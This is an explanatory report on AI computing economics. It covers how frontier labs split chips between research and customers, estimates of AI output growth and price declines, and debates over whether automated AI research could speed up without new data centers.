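Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁵ operations on chips that have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost $2 an hour each. At 25% utilization, the run needs about 11 million GPU-hours and costs about $22 million. Companies pay to develop a model before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released about three months later.

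OpenAI's percentage depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI had better evidence about the data center than about the number of operations. Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Mid-range values give a cost of about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02, which made up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them.

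These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments more often leave chips idle while researchers fix a failed job or wait for the next one to start. Even so, final runs were a minority at three companies whose research budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion. It is less certain that the proportions were the same in 2026.

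### The labs' research share of the world's chips

The estimates of chip use can be combined with the split between research and serving to show roughly how much of the world's AI computing the five labs use for research:

1. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents.
2. If 16 million were in operation worldwide, the labs used 38% of them.
3. If half of the labs' computing was for research, research used 19% of the world total.

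The result changes with the number of chips in operation:

| Chips in operation (H100-equivalents) | Five labs' share | Research share, at one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (six-month delay) | 51% | 26% |
| 16 million (three-month delay) | 38% | 19% |
| 20 million (no delay) | 31% | 15% |

The first and last rows are less consistent than the middle one. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume a delay of around three months. With a six-month delay, those two labs would also have had fewer working chips, and the 26% would fall to about 24%. The last row divides the chips the labs were using by all the chips ever sold, including those not yet installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in 2025 that installation took about three months and later that it took weeks. But manufacturers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the server, so some delay is certain.

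Uncertainty about the labs matters as much. Research would use 13% of the 16 million chips if all five labs were at the bottom of their ranges, and 27% if all were at the top. The estimates for all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside those limits, provided the one-half is right.

The assumption that research uses half of each lab's computing power is known to be roughly right only for OpenAI. Korinek and McKelvey make the same assumption, but Anthropic's reported spending suggests 60%. For DeepMind, Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that roughly 1 million H100-equivalents went to research, which would be more than 60% of the lab's total, but it calls this weak evidence. There is no comparable estimate for Meta or SpaceXAI. If the share were 60% at all five labs, their research would use 23% of the world's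 chips instead of 19%.

The line between research and serving customers is uncertain because labs also use inference internally. When a lab's model writes code for its researchers or generates data to train the next model, the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer a customer. Denain and Wu count generating training data as research. But a company could record its staff's use of a model together with its customers' use, since both may run on the same servers. A lab that handed more of its research to its own models could then appear to be spending more on inference and less on research.

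The 19% is also a share of the world's stock of chips, whereas data-center investment in the US accounts is new spending in one country. Some of the labs' chips are abroad, and new chips can be divided among users differently from those already installed. In 2025 the five labs' computing power grew by about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, while the world's stock roughly tripled to 16 million, an increase of about 10.7 million. The labs therefore took about 44% of the new capacity, compared with 38% of the stock.

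A share of computing capacity also does not equal a share of spending, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar and the labs' chips differ in age and make from everyone else's. Multiplying US data-center investment by 19% would therefore not give the amount spent on AI research. Estimating that amount would require knowing which of the new servers in the US went to the labs, what they cost, and how the labs divided them between researchers and customers.

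## Why AI output can grow far faster than AI spending

Chip counts measure how much computing the labs have, but not how much AI they get out of it. Chips and the methods for training and running models keep improving, so a dollar spent on AI buys more each year. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing rose 142% in 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output rose 2,271%. Quality-adjusted output is measured after correcting prices for improvements in what a dollar buys.

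Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also has a post at the Anthropic Institute, which ties him to one of the companies whose growth they are measuring. They disclose this, and according to the newsletter Import AI, he did most of the research before joining.

### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity because, for a given mix of chips, computing rises in line with power use. They take projections of data centers' electricity use and divide the total among types of chip, using each type's power draw and its share of the chips installed. This gives the hours each type ran. They multiply each type's hours by its rental price to get spending in dollars.

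For example, one gigawatt can power 690,000 H100s. Over a full year, they would provide about 6 billion chip-hours, worth $12 billion at a rental price of $2 an hour. This method values computing at its rental price whether a company owns or rents its chips, and it doesn't measure what companies paid for new equipment.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
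| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in computing | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Growth of 2,271% means output was almost 24 times as large as the year before. Computing grew about 213% a year, faster than spending, because newer chips do more work for the same rent. A dollar bought about 30% more computing in 2025 than in 2024.

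The growth rates for computing are believable, since Epoch AI's chip counts also imply that the world's working stock roughly tripled in 2025. But the level looks too high. If the 10.7 million is an average for the year, the figure for the United States alone is at least as high as the worldwide average of about 10 million implied by Epoch AI's counts. The dollar totals also depend on simplifications. Korinek and McKelvey keep each chip's rental price constant over the three years and use the lowest contract rate available. When they estimate worldwide spending from chip sales instead, it grows 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, so the two methods agree much better for 2025 than for 2024.

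Computing has since grown a little more slowly, by 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as the number of operations a chip performs. Korinek and McKelvey count only operations, which they acknowledge understates how much better new chips are.

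### The two price corrections

Korinek and McKelvey convert AI spending into quality-adjusted output by assuming that half of AI computing serves customers and half goes to research, then correcting the price of each half separately.

For serving customers, Korinek and McKelvey use price data from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Sellers charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. The data give the price of the cheapest model in each performance tier, with tiers based on scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). Korinek and McKelvey average the monthly price changes across tiers to form a price index. A new top tier enters the average only in its second month, so its arrival does not itself change the index.

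By this measure, the price per token falls about 97% a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions also get about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer falls 94% a year.

Suppose that a dollar buys 100 answers of a certain quality, each 1,000 tokens long. A year later:

1. The price per token has fallen so far that a dollar buys 3.5 million tokens instead of 100,000.
2. An answer now takes 2,200 tokens, so the dollar buys about 1,600 answers.
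3. The original 100 answers would cost about 6 cents.

Current-dollar statistics record $1 of spending in both years. If the buyer also spends 2.4 times as much, as the country did in 2025, the number of answers rises to about 3,900, or 39 times the original.

Estimating research output from spending requires correcting for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same model performance with less computing. Korinek and McKelvey use an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Their growth figures imply that a unit of computing does 2.8 times as much training as it did a year earlier.

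The estimates for 2025 break down as follows:

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Serving customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Everything else, mainly better models and methods | 12 times | 2.8 times |
| Quality-adjusted output | 39 times | 8.9 times |

The research column applies to work inside the labs. By this measure, research output would still have grown 3.7-fold with flat spending, if methods had kept improving at the same rate without the extra computing.

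The headline growth of over 2,000% is the simple average of 39 and 8.9, minus the starting level. This gives a lot of weight to whichever part grows fastest. For "AI GDP", their broader measure, Korinek and McKelvey use a Fisher index, which averages one growth rate calculated at old prices and another at new prices. Combining 39 and 8.9 the same way would give growth of about 1,750%.

Falling prices alone do little to raise spending. Demirer and colleagues provisionally estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, which leaves total spending almost unchanged. Lower prices therefore mainly increase output, which current-dollar figures miss, and the growth in spending must come mainly from other sources, such as new customers and new uses.

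### "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate what they call AI GDP. They imagine that all the data centers and AI research are on an island, while the people, power stations and factories are on the mainland. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it brings in from the mainland.

| AI GDP, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
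| Data-center labor | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| Total | 250.7 |

The services figure is 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind it, a ratio based on AI companies' reported profit margins. The $251 billion total is about equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

Training counts as investment because the island produces it. It creates "model capital", which improves the services the island sells later. The island also invests in chips and buildings, but the mainland makes them, so they count as imports too, and the two entries cancel. If companies had bought no new chips in 2025 and their old ones had done the same work, AI GDP that year would have been the same.

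AI GDP therefore leaves out the spending that is most visible in ordinary statistics. New servers count only once they are running, and only through the computing they supply. An unreleased model adds to AI GDP at the rental value of the computing used to make it, much as the official accounts value in-house research at cost. When a lab's researchers use the lab's own AI, that work stays on the island and is not part of the island's sales.

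Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew about 2,600% a year. It grew faster than AI output because the island's imports, such as electricity and labor, grew more slowly than its output. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Totals in constant dollars mean little when prices fall this fast, so this one should not be compared with the rest of GDP.

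The current-dollar parts of the estimate are more useful. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that national accountants sometimes compile "satellite accounts" for activities that cut across the standard industries. Korinek and McKelvey propose their spending and computing figures as building blocks for a satellite account on AI, which would not require changing GDP itself.

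### Other estimates of the fall in prices

The results depend more on the 94% annual price decline than on any other number, and other researchers' estimates of this decline range from similar to far smaller.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The first cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the second cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is extreme, since the average trend would give less than 50-fold over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance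 falls five- to tenfold a year.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much smaller price decline because he covers the whole market, as a price index for the national accounts must, while most studies follow the cheapest model at each level of capability. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and found that the price of a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that followed each model's own price would have shown a fall of only 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

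| Source | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, per token | 97% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | The same, allowing for longer answers | 94% |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark performance | 80–90% |
| Zhu | All list prices at constant capability, per token | 40% |
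| Zhu | Each model's own price, per token | 7% |

Part of the gap comes from using the cheapest model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, is a later version of the study behind Korinek and McKelvey's price data. It reports that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A customer who keeps using a closed model does not benefit when a new open model becomes the cheapest in its tier. This can't fully explain the gap, because even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year.

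The measured price decline also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with data on actual use in 2025, Zhu finds that prices fell 95% when weighted by tokens sold, very close to Korinek and McKelvey's result. Those data also come from OpenRouter, whose customers can switch models easily and so probably benefit from new bargains sooner than most buyers.

Zhu's own estimate is uncertain. Half of the fall in prices came in two months, February and September 2025, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. The annual fall is between 40% and 59%, depending on the statistical method. It is only around 30% if the calculation leaves out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Removing them hardly changes which models rank highest, but it changes the gaps between models, which a price index depends on.

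Zhu's index fell by about 56% during 2025. If we use that figure instead of 94%, the output of AI services grew about 450% that year rather than 3,754%, and combined AI output grew about 600% rather than 2,271%. That is still more than four times the growth rate of spending. However, the 56% fall is in the price per token. If answers also became 2.2 times as long, the price per answer hardly changed.

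Zhu finds no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data are too limited to rule one out. The token counts come from a single period in summer 2026, and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest costs. Roodman's figure is therefore the better guide to what a cost-conscious user can achieve, though Zhu's is better for the market as a whole. A lab running its own models at cost is closer to the cost-conscious user than to a typical customer paying list prices.

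Korinek and McKelvey also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. If companies cut prices by accepting lower margins, the drop in prices would overstate how much the technology improved.

### Benchmark scores and economic value

All these estimates except the 7% define quality by benchmark scores, so a model that gets better at tests without becoming more useful still counts as an improvement. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) point out that models quickly reached the top scores on early benchmarks such as the SAT and the bar exam, but that it remains difficult to measure what AI can actually do.

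One experiment suggests that the value of a better model depends on how people use it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compares consulting and data-analysis work by people alone, by people with AI help, and by AI alone. When the AI worked alone, training it with ten times as much compute raised the average grade by 0.51 points. When people used the AI, the quality of their work did not depend on the model, though larger models saved them more time. If people mostly use AI as an assistant, the economy could therefore gain much less from better models than one would expect from benchmark scores.

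In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if the benchmarks were perfect. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and little beyond it. A person who needs 100 answers saves $0.94 when the price of all 100 falls from $1 to 6 cents. Being able to buy another 1,500 adds little for that person, but an output index counts all 1,600 answers.

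Spending figures also seem to miss some value, because many people use chatbots for free and revenue-based statistics leave out this use. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes it because it starts from computing rather than sales. They add that users probably get much more value from AI than companies earn from it, as with earlier digital services.

### The assumed split between research and customers

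Korinek and McKelvey base the equal split on anecdotal evidence. Changing the split has a modest effect on total output. Growth in 2025 would be about 1,970% if research took 60% in both years, and about 2,570% if it took 40%.

The assumption matters much more for research alone. Korinek and McKelvey apply a share of one-half to all US AI computing, although that share may be about right for OpenAI. The five frontier labs' research used only about a fifth of the world's AI chips, so smaller developers, universities and other parts of the big technology companies would have to do an enormous amount of AI research to bring the total to half. The $110 billion for training and research in 2025 is therefore probably too high.

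The growth rate may also be wrong, because the split between research and services was changing. If research's share had fallen nationwide from 74% to 50%, as it did at OpenAI, research output would have grown about 6-fold in 2025 instead of 8.9-fold, and services output about 74-fold instead of 39-fold.

### How much US growth could be missing

Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound on the effect on GDP. If all the improvement in AI services had passed directly into final output, real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

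A rough calculation shows how figures this large can arise. AI services were worth $68 billion in 2024, or 0.23% of GDP. If their quantity grew 39-fold in 2025, the increase is worth almost 9% of GDP at 2024 prices but only 0.5% at 2025 prices. The average of the two is between 4% and 5% of GDP. Nearly all of that comes from valuing the new output at 2024 prices, which no longer applied by the end of 2025.

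The true effect should be far smaller because businesses buy much of this AI as an intermediate input. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on AI in each of two years and gets 16 times as much AI in the second. If statisticians corrected the price index, the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs would rise by the same amount. Real GDP would change only if the law firm produced more or better legal work and statisticians noticed the improvement.

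The correction does matter for AI that goes straight to final users. If Carpinelli and colleagues are right that these users account for a large share of AI computing, official figures miss more. US consumer price statistics would currently pick up little of the improvement. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of the same software products over time without statistically adjusting for quality. An index of this kind recorded a fall of only 7% a year.

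SemiAnalysis says the problem affects services more generally, because statisticians have no unit for quantities of legal advice or research and instead divide receipts by a price index. The price of a simple will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years. If a family now drafts one with AI for 50 cents, the lawyer's receipts disappear and the accounts show less legal output, although the family has the same will. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could help with or take over tasks worth about $1.5 trillion in wages, but says that this is exposed labor, not missing output. So far it has mostly found cases of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

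Korinek and McKelvey's argument is about the price indexes that turn current dollars into real growth. A reader of Import AI objects that any value AI adds must already appear in one of the components of GDP. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the current-dollar total omits a whole industry, but it does not address the price indexes.

Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that mismeasurement is large enough today to change headline growth materially. Even their upper bound of 4 points would leave growth far below the 19% a year needed for Christiano's "slow" takeoff. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also concludes that measurement errors are unlikely to be large enough to hide explosive growth. One of its arguments is that later revisions to US GDP have not been biased in one direction. This is weak evidence here, because revisions mostly add missing data and would not correct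 a price index that does not adjust for quality.

### Semiconductors, the internet and the productivity slowdown

Statisticians have met this problem before with computer chips. For decades, each generation of chips was much cheaper for its performance than the last, so the semiconductor industry's output grew enormously while its share of GDP stayed small and fairly stable. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to a country that exports more and more at ever lower prices.

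Official indexes understated even that price fall. Zhu describes research that found microprocessor manufacturers had stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale, so an index that followed the same chips missed the gains from new ones. AI companies now price their models in much the same way. In another case cited by Korinek and McKelvey, the official index overstated inflation for telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones.

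When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of the internet. Byrne and colleagues (2016) and Syverson (2017) concluded that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The slowdown also did not vary across countries as it should have if these errors had caused it. These findings are the best reason to doubt that GDP is missing a large AI boom now.

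Korinek and McKelvey accept them but think AI may eventually be different. Better chips and free websites made people more productive or better informed, so their benefits were limited by how much people could do with them. AI could instead replace human labor, first in office work and later, with better robots, in physical work. AI's output and the errors in measuring it could then grow without that limit.

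Today AI services compete mainly with each other, and each new model pushes the price down. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can do most of a worker's job, buyers will compare its price with a wage, and the price may fall more slowly or even rise. Growth in AI output would then show up in revenue and GDP, perhaps suddenly. They see the rising price of computing and businesses' fast-growing use of tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as early signs that this could happen.

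## Whether AI research can speed up without new data centers

AI research could speed up greatly even if data-center investment stayed flat. A lab can move chips from serving customers to research, or take over chips that other companies were using. Its researchers, human or AI, can also find algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

The stock of chips grows even when investment is flat, because companies that spend the same amount every year keep adding to what they have. The world's working stock grew by about 10.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, to 16 million. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, if companies had spent the same amount again the next year, they would have added 13.9 million and brought the stock to almost 30 million, an increase of 87%, ignoring chips that wore out.

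### Moving chips from customers to research

OpenAI split its chips roughly equally between research and customers in 2025. If a lab with that split raised research's share to 75%, its researchers would have 50% more computing power and its customers 50% less. Even if it stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would only double. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by 50% in about four and a half months and doubles in under eight. Moving chips from customers to research can therefore replace several months of new chips, but a lab can do this only once.

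Labs can shift computing between projects quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. The number of GPUs assigned to Astra models for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, fell 59% in a week. Researchers used more GPUs for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

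Those chips were already used for research, and taking chips from customers costs more. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic ran so short of capacity that it made use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more against subscribers' limits. A lab in that position would lose sales if it gave its researchers more chips during the day, but not if it let them use the chips that customers leave idle at night.

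### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated how much of the world's computing power OpenAI and Anthropic could take over. In its example, the two labs together start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did more recently, they would reach 80% in just over three years.

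Most of the labs' growth in this illustration comes from new chips. Over five years, the world's stock of computing power grows 243-fold and the labs' share of it grows about fourfold, so their computing power grows about 1,000-fold. Without new data centers, it could grow only about fourfold, through the larger share. If the labs also raised research's share of their own computing from 50% to 75%, their research compute would grow about sixfold. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI's research compute would grow that much in about 20 months.

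The companies that give up chips may replace them, so investment could still rise. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, for example, it was planning to expand its Colossus 2 data center to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that by late 2026 Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX, which had cut its rents by nearly 30%. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described startups that seemed to have rented too many chips. A lab can rent such spare capacity to expand its research quickly without anyone investing in new equipment.

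Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, their computing power can't grow much faster than the world total. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling the labs' computing power, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about half of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

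If data-center spending stops growing, the labs' computing power will grow more slowly. It can still grow, because flat spending adds chips and the chips keep improving. Data-center investment would then be a better guide to the labs' computing power than it is now, because the labs could no longer expand by taking chips from others.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Reallocating chips can raise research compute only by a limited factor. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, and AI may soon find many of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a feedback loop that needs no new hardware:

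1. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers.
2. They find methods that let AI do the same work with less computing.
3. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. The larger workforce finds further improvements.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The paper's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

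More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort with a number, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles a lab's AI workforce on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than discoveries get harder, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

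*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses historical data to estimate r at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

This calculation assumes that thinking is all that research needs. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips.

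### Whether experiments limit progress

A simple production function, a formula that turns inputs into output, shows how much depends on this. Let L be research labor, whether human or AI, K the computing power available for experiments, and Y the pace of progress. All three start at 1. In the first version,

Y = [0.5/L + 0.5/K]^(−1)

If labor rises a hundredfold and computing stays the same, Y is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. Even unlimited labor would only double the pace. Suppose every project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments. Enough AI researchers could reduce the thinking to almost nothing, but the experiments would still take six months.

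Now suppose that labor can replace computing more easily, perhaps because better researchers design smaller experiments:

Y = L^0.5 × K^0.5

With this formula a hundredfold rise in labor gives a tenfold pace, and there is no ceiling.

The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the first formula and 1 in the second. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on the pace of research. The table shows the pace of research when labor grows and computing does not, using the same family of formulas with equal weights on labor and computing.

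| Elasticity | 100 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

If labor rises a hundredfold, the pace is not much lower with an elasticity of 0.83 than with an elasticity of 1. The ceiling has a large effect only when the AI workforce becomes enormous. The table also doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find, which would slow progress in every row.

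### The case that computing is the bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only acceleration is unlikely. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing, and says that at this value an acceleration would end before software became even ten times as efficient. It also points out that software libraries and AI tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress.

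It also argues that AI has had the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress of any software field, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments help, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the correlation doesn't show whether more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments.

People who work at the labs also describe computing as a limit. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would move perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing. In a formula like the second one above, that guess implies exponents of about 0.7 for computing and 0.3 for labor, so a hundredfold rise in labor would make research only four times as fast.

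AI researchers also need chips to run on, and Inference Magazine points out that a lab could otherwise use those chips for experiments. It concludes that a lab should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. That goes too far, because AI can also write code and run experiments for people who have better ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but the company evidently found AI labor worth the chips it used.

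### The reply from Forethought

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of the elasticity between labor and capital imply that unlimited labor would make AI research between two and a hundred times as fast. Davidson gives several reasons to expect the speedup to be near the top of that range or above it.

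The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an AI workforce might grow by a factor of thousands or millions. They also count only additional workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median estimate was six times.

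Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, using models of the same ability. A skeptic can reply that the important experiments are nearly as large as the lab's biggest models and grow with them. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments each year. If they were what mattered, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is a good point but not a decisive one, because the labs were also hiring many more researchers, who could have made up for having fewer experiments.

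Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson bases this on reasoning about what abundant AI labor could do and on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements. Davidson also tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software gains alone will be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. A smaller acceleration without new chips must be more likely than that.

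### What the labs' own choices reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor in AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab should respond to that change by buying much more computing per employee if computing can easily replace labor, and only a little more if it can't.

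In the first model, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing is 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. The second model uses the number of experiments the size of the largest AI models instead of raw computing power. Labs kept paying for such experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value an elasticity of substitution can take. At zero, even unlimited AI labor would add nothing without more large experiments.

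The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated a very different ratio for OpenAI, with final training runs making up only about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong.

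Ho and Whitfill show that r depends heavily on which formula is used. If computing has an exponent of two-thirds in the second formula, labor has an exponent of only one-third, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by just 26%. This cuts r to about a third of its earlier value, which puts it below 1. A central estimate of 1.9, for instance, would fall to about 0.6. They propose that labs settle the question with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing.

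### Newer estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a lab with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more research tasks fast enough and the AI labor that the chips can supply also grows fast enough. A lab can't substitute one for the other, because even a huge number of weak AI researchers can't do work that is too hard for any of them.

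Tadepalli estimates that the return to research effort is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for the supply of AI labor, though both figures are very uncertain. As with r, progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. In simulations that draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges, progress accelerates 49% of the time. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

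The 49% figure doesn't answer the bottleneck objection, because Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out any limits from experiments or training. Including those limits would probably lower the figure.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point improvement in a lab's AI would have to make the lab's research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, their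 reported productivity rose by about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe each additional point now adds more than it used to. Their result is good evidence that research was not yet accelerating on its own by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the models labs have built since.

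### Algorithms that need larger models

Even if AI researchers find better algorithms without large experiments, a lab may need more chips to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If so, part of what looks like progress in algorithms has depended on growth in computing.

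Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of a lab's algorithms, T its training compute, and C the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the lab doesn't have enough computing to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. If capability worked this way, a fixed stock of chips would soon stop a software-only acceleration, however many AI researchers the lab ran.

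Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected more computing power every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well at the current size.

### Who pays for the research

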